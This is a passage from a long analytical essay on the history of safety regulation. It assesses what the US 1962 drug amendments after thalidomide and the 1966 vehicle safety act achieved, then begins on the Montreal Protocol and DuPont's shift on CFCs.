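Canada is a better guide than West Germany to how many injuries Kelsey prevented, because thalidomide was on sale in West Germany for four years and Merrell could have sold it in the United States for only about one year before the news from Hamburg. Canadian regulators cleared the drug in November 1960, pharmacies sold it on prescription from April 1961 until March 1962, and more than a hundred children with thalidomide injuries survived. The United States had about ten times as many people, so by this rough estimate, approval would have left at least a thousand more American children living with such injuries.

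It is harder to say how much of this depended on Kelsey. The best evidence is MER/29, a cholesterol medicine from the same company, Merrell. The FDA cleared it in the spring of 1960, under the same law and only months before the thalidomide application arrived, even though one of the agency's own pharmacologists had objected. The drug went on to cause cataracts, and investigators later found that Merrell had falsified animal data. A more trusting reviewer than Kelsey could easily have let the 60 days run out on thalidomide.

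However, Kelsey's own judgement may have been indispensable only for a short time, starting with the first deadline in November 1960, when the only known problem with the file was that it was thin. From February 1961, any competent reviewer who read the British journals had a specific safety problem to raise. East Germany's expert committee also turned the drug down. Kelsey very likely made the difference in the months before February, with the help of two colleagues whose objections strengthened her case.

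Without the 1938 clause, Merrell could have begun selling thalidomide in 1960 no matter who worked at the FDA. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* similarly notes, though for a different purpose, that the FDA could have rejected thalidomide under rules in force since 1938.

### A law about something else

Thalidomide nevertheless led to a new law, which was mainly about whether drugs work. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had held hearings on the drug industry since 1959. He was mainly concerned about high prices, and his bill would have limited drug patents and required proof that medicines worked. By June 1962 the Senate Judiciary Committee had removed or weakened much of what he wanted.

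In July the *Washington Post* published Morton Mintz's article about Kelsey, the "heroine" of the FDA who had kept thalidomide out of the country. Kefauver's subcommittee had given Mintz the story in what Carpenter, quoted in the Asterisk review, calls "a carefully timed leak". President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August. The Kefauver–Harris amendments passed both houses with no votes against, and Kennedy signed them in October.

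They required manufacturers to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug was effective for the uses on its label, which the law defined as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. The FDA now had to approve each drug before it could be sold, whereas previously a drug could go on sale if the agency didn't object. Researchers had to obtain consent from most trial participants, and companies had to report adverse reactions. The FDA also gained control over prescription drug advertising, part of what Copeland's side had lost in 1938. The final law omitted the patent provisions.

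Of these, the end of automatic approval and the tighter control of experiments had the most to do with thalidomide. Kefauver had proposed the efficacy rule before most Americans had heard of the drug. Whittington describes how FDA officials had already begun to weigh a drug's benefits against its risks instead of merely keeping poisons off the market. Opponents objected that the 1938 Act gave the agency no authority to do this. The 1962 amendments settled the argument in the FDA's favour, so part of the apparently sudden change that year was legal approval of what the agency was already doing.

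Thalidomide also changed the rules in countries that had neither Kefauver nor Kelsey. According to *Phenylbutazone (Bute, PBZ, EPZ)*, a history of a painkiller, Britain created a Committee on Safety of Drugs and a system of "yellow cards" for doctors to report suspected side effects. The countries of the European Economic Community agreed in 1965 that no medicine should go on sale without authorisation. Since so many governments tightened control after the same disaster, the United States would probably have done something similar even without the leak. It is less certain that it would have required companies to prove their drugs work, because that rule depended on a bill already being in Congress.

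### Twenty years of reviewing

In October 1962 American pharmacies were full of medicines that the FDA had cleared for safety alone. The new law applied to these too, but the agency had far too few staff to check them. In 1966 it asked the National Academy of Sciences to do the work, and the Academy recruited about 30 panels of specialists to review the evidence for drugs cleared since 1938.

The FDA took almost two decades to act on their findings. By 1984 it had dealt with 3,443 products. It had found 2,225 of them effective and 1,051, nearly a third, not effective, with 167 cases still open. Patients had been taking some of the ineffective products for decades. Steven Galson, who became head of the FDA's drug centre in 2005, has said that many drugs sold before 1962 were ineffective for their labelled uses, and these figures support his claim.

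Companies fought the results. Upjohn went to court to save Panalba, a profitable combination of two antibiotics that the reviewers considered more dangerous than one of them alone and no more effective. Disputes like this forced the FDA to spell out what the 1962 law meant. Its 1970 regulations required an adequate and well-controlled study to have a clear objective, a valid comparison (such as with a dummy pill or an established treatment), steps to reduce bias and a sound method of analysis. A federal appeals court upheld the withdrawal of Panalba that year, and in 1973 the Supreme Court approved the FDA's general approach. Until then, companies could still argue that doctors' good experience with a drug was enough evidence.

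The people behind those rules were mostly pharmacologists and statisticians little known to the public. According to *Power to the People or to the Professionals?* (Melnick, 2011), Carpenter's history shows that the FDA became powerful by adopting the professional standards of clinical pharmacologists and building a network of like-minded experts in universities and industry. Some companies were already running randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the drug, before 1962. The Asterisk review argues that the FDA's demands sped up their adoption, and contrasts this with the rest of medicine, where a typical research finding takes an estimated 17 years to reach patients. The comparison is loose, but it fits the order of events, in which scientists developed the method before the law gave every company a reason to use it.

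Control after approval developed more slowly. No trial of a few thousand people can reliably detect a reaction that affects one patient in 50,000, so regulators depend on doctors and companies to report what they see. In 1968 ten countries began to pool such reports through the World Health Organization. But reporting systems can miss a problem for years, and they have little influence over what doctors prescribe. *Pockets of Weakness in Strong Institutions*, a study of psychiatric drugs between 1938 and 1982, quotes a regulatory official, Richard Crout, who thought in 1978 that even aggressive regulation was unlikely to change physicians' behaviour much. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, but the FDA was slow to act on the evidence, and the drug stayed on sale until 2004. Between 2000 and 2006 the share of Americans who thought the agency did a good job of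 ensuring that drugs were safe and effective fell from 61 to 36 percent.

Regulators and drug companies from the United States, Europe and Japan did not begin to write common technical rules, including a guideline on the conduct of trials, until 1990. Before that, the protection a patient received depended heavily on the country. According to an early essay on drug regulation in the Cato Institute's archive, manufacturers made broader claims and gave fewer warnings in Latin America than in the United States, where their promotional material had to meet FDA standards. The same companies often sold in both places, so the difference is fairly good evidence that the rules affected what they told doctors.

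Passing a law is not enough, though. *Global and national actions to prevent trade in substandard and adulterated medicines* reports that more than 300 children, most of them under five, died in The Gambia, Uzbekistan and Indonesia in 2022 after taking cough syrups contaminated with diethylene glycol and the related ethylene glycol. Diethylene glycol was the solvent in Massengill's elixir, and its danger had been public knowledge for 85 years. To prevent such poisonings, somebody has to test the ingredients that arrive at the factory and check the factory itself, year after year.

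### What the 1962 law cost

A safety rule can also do harm by keeping out medicines that would have helped people. The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure this harm in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He used data from before 1962 to estimate how the number of new drugs each year depended on the size of the market for medicines, then projected how many would have appeared without the amendments. Companies introduced about 40 new chemical entities (drugs based on a substance not previously sold) a year before 1962 and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman's projection stayed near the old level, so he attributed practically the whole drop to the law.

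He then looked for the amendments' benefit. He reasoned that if doctors had been wasting patients' money on useless new drugs before 1962, sales of those drugs should have collapsed as doctors learned the truth, and sales of new drugs after 1962 should have held up better. He found little difference and concluded that the market had already been removing bad drugs. He estimated that, overall, the amendments cost consumers as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their prescription medicines.

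Critics replied that the number of new drugs had peaked at the end of the 1950s and was falling before Kennedy signed the law. It fell in other countries too. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain and found that new drugs per dollar of research had dropped about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. Britain had also tightened its controls, but less severely, so the comparison suggests that the amendments roughly doubled the cost of developing a drug and that something else, perhaps a shortage of easy discoveries, accounted for the rest of the increase. That effect is still large, though smaller than Peltzman's. FDA officials added that the missing drugs were mostly of little medical importance, which is hard to check because it depends on who decides what is important.

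A worse problem with Peltzman's estimate of the benefit is that he assumed doctors soon notice when a drug does not work. The review of older drugs found hundreds of ineffective products that doctors had prescribed for years. He probably overestimated the law's harm and underestimated its benefit. But he was right that the law did some harm, which is easy to overlook because newspapers don't report the deaths of patients who needed a drug that nobody developed.

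### Approval standards in 2025 and 2026

New drugs in the United States must still meet the legal standard of "substantial evidence" set in 1962, but the FDA accepts less evidence than it once did. Since 1992 the agency has been able to approve drugs for serious diseases on indirect measures, such as whether a tumour shrinks, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. It had usually asked for two trials, but in 1997 Congress confirmed that one good trial with supporting evidence could be enough. In February 2026 two of the FDA's leaders, Vinay Prasad and Marty Makary, announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that a single trial would become the default.

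The Asterisk reviewer, who joined the FDA in 2008, thinks the agency is far better than it was in the 1970s because it reviews drugs faster and tells companies in advance what evidence it expects. But the reviewer also reports that the agency lost an estimated 15 percent of its employees in the 2025 cuts, including many of its most experienced leaders, and that political appointees were overruling staff decisions. Congress had not repealed the rules of 1938 or 1962. It will take several years to see whether medicines stay as safe with fewer people to apply those rules.

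A few disasters and laws explain how regulators gained the power to stop a drug before sale, but they mostly don't explain the other improvements in medicine safety. Britain had no general system for vetting new drugs until after thalidomide. Without the 1938 clause, the United States would probably have waited as long, so the clause brought licensing forward by about 25 years, including the year when it mattered most. The clause was therefore decisive, though many people deserve credit for it. Thousands of specialists worked over several decades to get better at ensuring that medicines work and at spotting harm after approval. They needed the 1962 law mainly for the authority to insist on these improvements. Nobody has a continuous count of deaths from new drugs since the 1930s, so it is impossible to say whether the 1938 clause or the specialists' work saved more lives.

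## Did the 1966 safety law make American cars safer, or were deaths already falling?

A car crash involves two collisions. The car hits something, and a fraction of a second later the people inside hit the car. Until the 1950s, American safety campaigns focused almost entirely on preventing the first collision and urged drivers to be careful. Cars of that period had rigid steering columns that could crush a driver's chest, hard metal dashboards, and doors that flew open on impact.

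A small group of researchers and doctors worked on the second collision. Hugh DeHaven, who had survived a mid-air crash as a trainee pilot in 1917, studied people who had lived through falls from high buildings, and later ran a programme at Cornell University that collected reports of crash injuries. John Stapp, an Air Force physician, rode rocket sleds to test how much sudden deceleration the human body can stand. Surgeons who operated on crash victims pressed manufacturers for padded dashboards and seat belts. By the early 1960s some states required belts in the front seats of new cars, and in 1964 Congress ordered the government to buy only cars that met federal safety standards.

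Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out in November 1965. The first chapter attacked one model, the Chevrolet Corvair, but much of the rest drew on the researchers' work to explain the second collision to the public. At the beginning of March 1966, President Lyndon Johnson sent Congress a traffic safety bill that would have allowed officials to set safety standards for new cars. A few days later, General Motors admitted that it had been investigating Nader. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which both houses passed with no votes against and Johnson signed in September, required officials to set those standards. Some federal law was therefore probably on its way before the scandal, but the scandal made it stricter, much as the deaths of 1937 led Congress to add a clause to a drug bill it was already considering.

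Under the Act, manufacturers certify their own cars and officials test some of them afterwards, whereas the drug laws require approval before sale. The first 20 standards took effect in January 1968, and the agency that wrote them became NHTSA in 1970.

### A century of decline

The best-known sceptic about the Act is Leonard Evans, who was a researcher at General Motors from 1967 to 2000. Two academics, Vernick and Teret, had called the American record since 1966 a public health success and credited regulation and lawsuits. In *Evans Responds*, Evans (2004) agreed that the fatality rate fell by 72 percent between 1966 and 2001, but pointed out that it had already fallen by 75 percent between 1921 and 1956, before the federal government regulated cars. The average annual fall was 3.9 percent in the earlier period and 3.6 percent in the later one. Vernick and Teret had drawn attention to Evans's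 work for General Motors, which had an obvious interest in the answer, but anyone can check his arithmetic against public figures.

Other sources also show a long decline. *Toward an Effective Long-Term Strategy for Preventing Motor Vehicle Crashes and Injuries* reports that deaths per distance travelled fell 94 percent between 1921 and 2002. The economists Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, put the average decline at 3 percent a year from 1920 to 2010.

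The decline stopped after 2010. According to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), the fatality rate was 1.08 in 2014, the lowest on record, then rose to 1.38 in 2021 during the pandemic and fell back to 1.10 in 2025, almost the same as in 2010. In the first half of 2026 it was 1.02, down from 1.05 in the same months of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. The rate is usually lower in the first half of the year than in the second, so the figure for all of 2026 will probably be somewhat higher.

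Evans's two periods leave out the ten years before the Act. The rate fell from about 6.0 in 1956 to 4.9 in 1961, then rose to about 5.5 in 1966, a net fall of less than a tenth over the decade. In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, a study for NHTSA, Kahane (2015) counted 28,087 deaths among people in cars and light trucks in 1961 and 39,130 in 1966. Many of the additional drivers were teenagers born after the Second World War. Although the rate had been falling for most of the century, Congress passed the Act when driving was becoming more dangerous. The rate then fell in each of the next ten years.

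Evans's other argument is that countries with different policies did better. The British fatality rate fell by 84 percent between 1966 and 2001, and if the American rate had fallen as much, about 17,000 fewer Americans would have died in 2001. Evans (2004), in *The dramatic failure of US safety policy*, found that the number of deaths fell by 16 percent in the United States from 1979 to 2002, compared with 46 percent in Britain, 50 percent in Canada and 51 percent in Australia. Averaging several such comparisons, Evans estimated that some 200,000 Americans died over those years because the country had not improved as much as the others.

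Evans blames this on Nader and the lawyers who came to dominate American safety policy. Evans argues that they concentrated on vehicles, and above all on airbags, while other countries made people wear seat belts. In 1977 NHTSA justified an airbag requirement with an estimate that airbags alone would cut the risk of death by 40 percent. Evans puts the reduction for people without belts at about 12 percent.

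The comparison is good evidence that American policy could have saved many more people, but much weaker evidence that vehicle standards achieved nothing, because Britain, Canada and Australia regulated cars too. Seat belt laws, the policy Evans most wanted, work only if cars have belts. The complaint that Nader's book directed attention to "a dozen or so deaths" fits the chapter on the Corvair, but the book also covered steering columns and dashboards, which were killing people in every make of car.

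### Why deaths did not drop suddenly

Evans looked for a dip in deaths per registered vehicle after the 1966 Act and found none. But there was little reason to expect one, because the standards applied only to new cars and Americans went on driving their old ones. Manufacturers had also introduced some of the improvements a year or two early, partly to keep selling to the government. Kahane estimates that in 1975, seven years after the first standards took effect, the average car or light truck on the road was still less than 10 percent safer than one from 1955.

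A steady decline can also have different causes at different times. To look for this, Kahane split the fall in deaths per mile among people in cars and light trucks into two parts. The rate fell 81 percent between 1960 and 2012. Safer vehicles, including greater use of belts, reduced the risk by 56 percent, and everything else reduced it by 57 percent. Each percentage applies to the risk that the other leaves, so safer vehicles cut the risk to 44 percent of its 1960 level, and everything else cut it to 43 percent of that, or 19 percent of the 1960 level.

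The two parts shrank at different times, so the main cause of the decline changed, which the overall fatality rate does not show. Most of the fall in risk due to everything other than vehicles came between 1965 and 1975, when the post-war generation grew out of its most dangerous years and the government opened many of the Interstate highways. From 1983 to 2012 that risk fell by only about a sixth, while the risk due to vehicles fell by half. On these figures, the long decline would have slowed greatly in the early 1980s if cars had stopped improving and people had not begun to wear belts.

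Kahane's figure for "everything else" is what remains after subtracting the estimate for vehicles, so if vehicles contributed less than Kahane thinks, roads and drivers contributed more, and vice versa.

The decline was also less smooth than averages over 35 years suggest. *Temporal trends in motor vehicle fatalities in the United States* fitted a series of straight lines to the data and found that the pace changed several times between 1968 and 2010. The rate for men fell quickly until the 1990s and then stalled for about a decade, while the rate for women fell more slowly but kept falling. Neither the Act nor a general tendency for driving to get safer explains that difference on its own.

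### Counting lives device by device

To measure what safer vehicles achieved, NHTSA's statisticians separately estimated the percentage by which each safety device reduced the risk of death. They compared deaths in models made just before and just after a manufacturer introduced the device. Kahane then applied these percentages to the records of actual deaths.

One of Kahane's examples starts with 1,000 drivers who would die in head-on crashes in cars with no modern safety equipment. A steering column that absorbs energy cuts the deaths by 12.1 percent, to 879. Belts cut the remaining deaths by 42 percent, to 510, and airbags cut those by 25.3 percent, to 381. Together the three devices save 619 people. In practice Kahane works backwards from recorded deaths. If the records contain 381 such deaths in cars with all three devices, he infers that another 619 drivers survived crashes that would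 have killed them without the devices. He calls this "a leap of faith", because nobody can identify the 619.

For 1960 to 2012 the method gives 613,501 lives saved.

| Technology | Lives saved, 1960–2012 | Share (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | 329,715 | 54 |
| Steering columns that absorb energy | 79,989 | 13 |
| Frontal airbags | 42,856 | 7 |
| Stronger door locks | 42,135 | 7 |
| Safer dashboards and interiors | 34,477 | 6 |
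| Side-impact protection | 32,288 | 5 |
| Others, including brakes and child seats | 52,041 | 8 |

Kahane removes the devices newest first, and this order affects each device's share of the total but not the total itself. If the example counted belts before the steering column, with the same percentages, belts would get credit for saving 420 drivers instead of 369. A different order probably wouldn't change belts' rank in the table, because they are so far ahead of every other device.

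These are lives saved by equipment, whoever was responsible for putting it in the car. Carmakers strengthened door locks during the 1960s, for example, and the federal standard adopted what the industry had already agreed on. In *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) tried to separate the effects of the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) from those of voluntary action by manufacturers. They estimate that safety technologies saved more than 860,000 lives between 1968 and 2019, and they attribute 552,174 of these, or 64 percent, to the standards and the rest to voluntary action. The standards account for about 63 percent of the benefits in money terms.

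To make this division, they look at what share of new vehicles already had a device when NHTSA first proposed to require it. If 30 percent had it, they treat 30 percent as voluntary in every later year and credit any further increase to the standard. If half of new cars have the device the next year and all of them have it the year after, they credit the standard with 20 percent of new cars in the first of those years and 70 percent in the second.

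This probably gives the standards too much credit, because it assumes that no more manufacturers would have adopted the device without a rule. For example, the share of new light trucks with electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, rose from 16.8 percent in 2004 to 49.4 percent in 2007, five years before it became compulsory in every new model. Many buyers would surely have got it without a standard, though more slowly.

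The study also errs in the other direction, because it counts a company as acting voluntarily if it installed something in expectation of a rule but before NHTSA had formally proposed one. In 1965 and 1966 carmakers had good reason to expect rules. They also wanted to sell to the government, whose purchasing standards called for several of the same improvements. This may partly explain why Simons and colleagues credit voluntary measures with 669 of the 812 lives that safety equipment saved in 1968. The standards first accounted for more than half of the lives saved in a year in 1986, and their share has since risen to about 69 percent.

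Even so, for most of the Act's first two decades, equipment that companies had introduced before any formal proposal saved more people than equipment they added afterwards. So American cars did not become safer only because Congress forced reluctant companies to change them.

### Belts that few people wore

Seat belts account for over half of the lives saved in Kahane's table, but for years most Americans did not use them. Saving those lives required three developments. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, designed the modern belt, which crosses both the lap and the chest and fastens with one hand. The first federal standards required lap belts in new cars, with shoulder belts for the front outer seats. From the mid-1980s, states passed laws that required people to wear them.

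Wearing a seat belt reduces the risk of death in a crash by about 45 percent. Suppose 1,000 people are in crashes that would kill them without a belt. If 15 percent of them wear belts, that is 150 people, of whom about 68 survive. If 88 percent wear belts, about 396 survive. The cars are the same in both cases, so the additional 328 people survive only because more people wear belts.

NHTSA's yearly estimates follow this pattern. Belts saved 978 people in 1975 but only 575 in 1980, when more cars had belts but fewer people used them. In 1988 belts saved 5,959 people, about ten times as many as in 1980. (These estimates are lower than Kahane's because they count only the people who would have died if nobody had worn a belt and the cars had otherwise been the same.) New York began to enforce the first state belt law in January 1985, and Maheshri and Winston report that national belt use rose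 from 19 percent that year to about 68 percent in 1995, when 49 states had some kind of belt law.

Vehicle safety technologies together saved 4,835 lives in 1984 and 11,292 in 1988. Kahane calls the state laws requiring seat belt use the only cause of an abrupt improvement in the whole period. Most cars had already had belts for more than a decade. State legislators were therefore responsible for the nearest thing to a turning point in the record, almost twenty years after the Act.

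The Act did help to bring it about, though. In July 1984 Elizabeth Dole, the secretary of transportation, used the Act to require airbags or automatic belts in new cars. She offered to drop the requirement if states with two thirds of the population passed belt laws by 1989. To avoid the expense, carmakers then spent heavily on lobbying states for such laws. New York had already passed one, but many of the states that followed did so under this pressure.

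All three steps were necessary, but some would have been easier to replace than others. DeHaven and a colleague, Roger Griswold, had patented a three-point belt in 1955, before Bohlin, although theirs was more awkward to use. Lap belts were common in new cars before the federal rule, but shoulder belts were rare, and it is hard to say how fast they would have spread without the rule, since most drivers ignored the belts they had. Making people wear belts was the hardest step to replace. After years of advertising to promote seat belts, only about one in seven Americans wore them in the early 1980s.

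Evans's criticism of American policy is strongest on seat belt laws. The Australian state of Victoria began requiring people to wear belts in 1970, and other countries soon followed. If American states had done the same, they could have saved thousands of people a year with equipment already in the cars.

### What crash records leave out

Maheshri and Winston think most research of this kind is unsound because it relies on police reports, which cover only journeys that end in a crash. Safety equipment may also affect how often people crash. A driver's risk of dying is the chance of crashing multiplied by the chance of dying in a crash, and crash records can only be used to estimate the second.

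Suppose a seat belt cuts the chance of dying in a crash by 45 percent but makes the driver a little bolder, so that crashes become 10 percent more common. The driver's overall risk of dying in a crash then falls by 39.5 percent, since 0.55 × 1.10 = 0.605. Crashes would have to rise by about 82 percent to cancel the benefit. People who wear belts also tend to be more careful in other ways, so a simple comparison of wearers with non-wearers can overstate the belt's effect.

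Maheshri and Winston compare two sets of results to show that this matters. Studies of crashes generally find that belts reduce deaths by 40 to 60 percent. Studies that compare states' death rates before and after a belt law find reductions of only 4 to 9 percent. Maheshri and Winston prefer the second set because it includes everyone on the road, and they conclude that policymakers who relied on the first set expected far too much.

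But most of that gap has a simpler explanation. Crash studies estimate the effect of a belt on someone who starts wearing one, whereas a new law changes the habits of only some people. If a law raises belt use from 20 to 40 percent, and belts reduce risk by 45 percent, deaths among people in cars should fall by about 10 percent. Total road deaths should fall by less, because belts don't protect pedestrians or motorcyclists. The first people to obey are also likely to be the most careful drivers, who needed belts least. A 4 to 9 percent fall in deaths after a law is therefore roughly what one would expect if belts work nearly as well as NHTSA says.

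Maheshri and Winston acknowledge that the studies measure different quantities, but think this cannot explain so large a contrast. They add that belt use rose from about 70 to 92 percent between 2000 and 2023, while deaths fell by only 2 percent. But Americans drove almost a fifth more miles in 2023, so deaths per mile fell by about 18 percent. The rise in belt use alone should have reduced the risk for people in cars by about 14 percent. The other safety equipment that spread in those years therefore seems to have added little, but more pedestrians were dying and more drivers had smartphones, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

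Their criticism applies more strongly to the grand totals. Kahane estimates that 613,501 more people would have died if Americans had driven exactly as they did, on the same roads, in cars without the equipment. He concedes that they might have driven differently. With occupant deaths climbing towards 60,000 a year, voters might have demanded lower speed limits or stricter licensing, and some people would have stayed at home on weekend nights. The total is useful for comparing devices, but it is probably too high as an estimate of how many more people would really have died.

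### Did drivers cancel the benefit?

Sam Peltzman, whose study of the 1962 drug amendments had come out two years earlier, made the boldest version of this argument in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He reasoned that a driver in a hurry weighs the time saved by driving fast against the risk of injury. If the government makes a crash less likely to kill the driver, the driver will use some of the extra safety to go faster. Crashes will then become more frequent, and more pedestrians will be hurt, because features like padded dashboards don't protect them.

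To test this, Peltzman used data from before 1966 to relate the death rate to factors such as income, alcohol consumption, speed and the number of young drivers, then projected what the rate would have been without regulation. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20 percent higher without the new equipment, but Peltzman found that the actual figure was close to his projection. Some of his results suggested that fewer people in cars and more pedestrians were dying, as his theory predicted. He concluded that the standards had not reduced total deaths.

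Leon Robertson, an injury researcher, replied in 1977 that the projection was unreliable. Many of Peltzman's explanatory factors had risen together since the war, so the statistics could not separate their effects, and small changes to the model gave quite different results. Peltzman had also included deaths that the standards could not have prevented, such as those of motorcyclists, whose numbers were growing fast for unrelated reasons.

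In 1981 Robertson tried a better test, comparing old and new cars that were on the road in the same years. If Peltzman was right, cars that met the federal standards should have hit more pedestrians than older cars. Robertson found no sign of this, and estimated that the standards had saved about 37,000 lives between 1975 and 1978. The test is imperfect because people who buy new cars differ from those who drive old ones, but it does not depend on a forecast of what would have happened to the whole country without the standards.

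In 1984 the economists Robert Crandall and John Graham analyzed the same kind of data as Peltzman, with nine more years of it. Peltzman's figures ended in 1972, when many cars on the road did not meet the standards, but by the time of the new study most did. Crandall and Graham found some evidence that drivers had taken more risks, but the number of lives saved inside cars was much larger than any increase in deaths outside them.

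Peltzman was right that engineers had ignored drivers' behaviour, but he was wrong that it wiped out the benefit of safer cars. Later research has mostly found that drivers cancel some of the benefit of some devices. Winston and Maheshri, with Fred Mannering, reported in 2006 that riskier driving seemed to offset the gains from early airbags and antilock brakes. But when Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied state belt laws in 2003, they found no significant evidence that people drove more dangerously once they were wearing belts. It makes sense that the response would vary by device, because drivers can feel antilock brakes working and may learn to brake later, but few know how their steering column would behave in a crash.

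### Drunk driving, roads and ambulances

About half of the fall in risk since 1960 came from factors other than vehicles, and much of that half was not the result of deliberate safety efforts. In the 1960s and 1970s the average driver got older, women did a larger share of the driving, and people moved from the countryside to cities, where crashes are less deadly. The largest single-year fall came in 1974, when fuel was scarce after the oil embargo and the government introduced a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour to save petrol. Deaths among people in cars and light trucks fell by a fifth, from 38,739 to 31,145.

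Campaigns against drunk driving were deliberate. Candy Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980, after a drunk driver killed her daughter. The group soon had chapters across the country, and in 1984 Congress threatened to withhold highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. States also increased penalties and later lowered the legal alcohol limit. According to Kahane, drunk driving accounted for over 40 percent of road deaths in 1984 and 31 percent in 2012. If other deaths had stayed the same, that drop would mean about 13 percent fewer deaths in total. This is at best a rough measure of what the campaigns achieved, because sober driving also became more common for reasons outside the campaigners' control.

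Engineers also made roads safer. Interstate highways have no crossroads, and a barrier or a wide strip of grass separates opposing traffic, so their fatality rate is about half the national average. In 1956 President Eisenhower signed the law that paid for most of the system, mainly to improve transport. Thousands of local engineers made smaller changes, such as guardrails, better signs and rumble strips that wake a drifting driver. NHTSA has estimated the lives saved by belts and airbags but not by each of these road improvements, because comparing a road before and after a change is much harder than comparing two versions of the same car.

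Medical care also improved. In the mid-1960s funeral homes ran about half of the country's ambulance services because their vehicles could carry a person lying down, and many crews had almost no training. Over the next two decades, trained paramedics replaced these crews and specialised trauma centres opened. Ambulance crews in some areas now give blood before the patient reaches hospital. In research cited by NHTSA, this reduced deaths among patients with severe bleeding by 37 percent.

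These improvements were partly connected to the events of 1966. On the day he signed the vehicle safety law, Johnson also signed the Highway Safety Act, which required states to set up programmes on drunk driving, driver licensing, road design and emergency care or lose some of their federal money. Nobody has worked out how many lives that second law saved. It may have saved many, but the usual story about Nader and General Motors leaves it out.

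### How much of the credit belongs to the Act?

The 1966 vehicle safety law did make American cars safer, but it was one of many causes of the fall in deaths. The fatality rate had already been falling for decades, apart from a setback in the early 1960s, and would almost certainly have started falling again in the 1970s as young drivers grew older and traffic moved to better roads. Safer vehicles and belt use account for about half of the improvement between 1960 and 2012. The standards were probably responsible for somewhat less than two thirds of that half, or perhaps a third of the total improvement, and they could have done much less without state laws requiring people to wear belts.

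A third of that improvement is still probably hundreds of thousands of lives. Most of them were saved by the standards that the Act allowed officials to keep adding for fifty years, rather than by the first 20 rules. Without Nader, Congress would probably have passed a weaker law in 1966 and might have strengthened it within a few years, because other rich countries were starting to regulate cars too. Car safety is therefore better explained by many small contributions than by one book and one law. The clearest exception is the seat belt laws of the 1980s, which within four years more than doubled the number of lives that safety equipment saved each year.

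## Did the Montreal Protocol save the ozone layer in one step?

American rules could make American cars safer whatever other countries did, but no country could protect the ozone layer alone, because the gases that damage it spread around the planet. A ban in one country achieves little if factories elsewhere make up the difference. Governments dealt with this through the Montreal Protocol, a treaty they adopted in September 1987. According to the World Meteorological Organization's article *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025), many people consider it the most successful environmental treaty ever.

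Most of the damage came from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon that chemists developed around 1930 as non-flammable, non-toxic refrigerants. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Winds carry them up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂) and chlorine monoxide. When the chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms pair up and release the chlorine, which can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules this way. According to NOAA (2026), the American agency for the oceans and atmosphere, a ring of wind over Antarctica traps air cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere, and contact with the cloud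 particles lets chlorine and bromine destroy ozone. This causes the ozone hole, a deep thinning of the layer every southern spring.

### From a theory to a treaty

Nobody had detected any loss of ozone when Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, published this theory in *Nature* in June 1974. James Lovelock, a British scientist, had already found CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, far from any factory, but had thought them harmless. Other chemists had worked out that chlorine could destroy ozone, but they were thinking of chlorine from other sources, such as rockets. So someone else would probably have linked CFCs to ozone loss within a few years.

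Spray cans were the largest use of CFCs, and people could easily give them up. Many Americans switched to roll-on deodorants and pump sprays, and in 1975 the manufacturer S.C. Johnson stopped using CFCs in its products. Richard Benedick, who later led the American treaty negotiators, wrote that the market for spray cans shrank by nearly two thirds before any federal rule took effect. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps.

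World production of the two main CFCs had been growing by more than 10 percent a year, but between 1974 and 1982 it fell by about a quarter. Then it rose again because factories were using more CFCs in refrigerators, foam and the cleaning of electronic parts, and by 1987 it was almost back to its 1974 level. The boycotts and bans had reduced only the use that was easiest to replace. Still, if production had kept growing by 10 percent a year, it would have more than tripled by 1987. Growth would probably have slowed anyway, so the boycotts and bans prevented less than that, but they gave scientists and diplomats several years they turned out to need.

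In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but did not limit any chemical. WMO (2025) says the convention provided the framework for joint observations and scientific assessments.

Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station at Halley Bay, where the survey had measured ozone since 1957, had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. An American satellite had also recorded the low values. The software had marked them as suspect, and NASA scientists were already investigating them. The British team probably sped up the discovery by a year at most.

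The ozone hole's part in the treaty is disputed, though it looks like a classic focusing event. Benedick said the negotiators deliberately left it out of their discussions because nobody yet knew its cause. The strongest evidence of the cause came from research aircraft that flew through the hole from southern Chile in August and September 1987 and found that ozone dropped where chlorine monoxide rose. The scientists announced their first results two weeks after the signing in Montreal. Benedick had some reason to emphasise diplomacy over luck, and it is hard to believe that delegates could ignore a widely reported hole the size of a continent. Still, governments agreed to the first cuts before they had proof that CFCs caused the hole.

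### DuPont changes its position

The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In the mid-1970s it promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health, but it spent the following decade arguing that no such evidence existed. Around 1980 it stopped most of its research on substitutes.

In 1983 DuPont hired an atmospheric chemist from NOAA to help it interpret the new findings on ozone, according to a biographical note in NOAA (2022). In September 1986 the company came out in favour of an international limit on CFCs and said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

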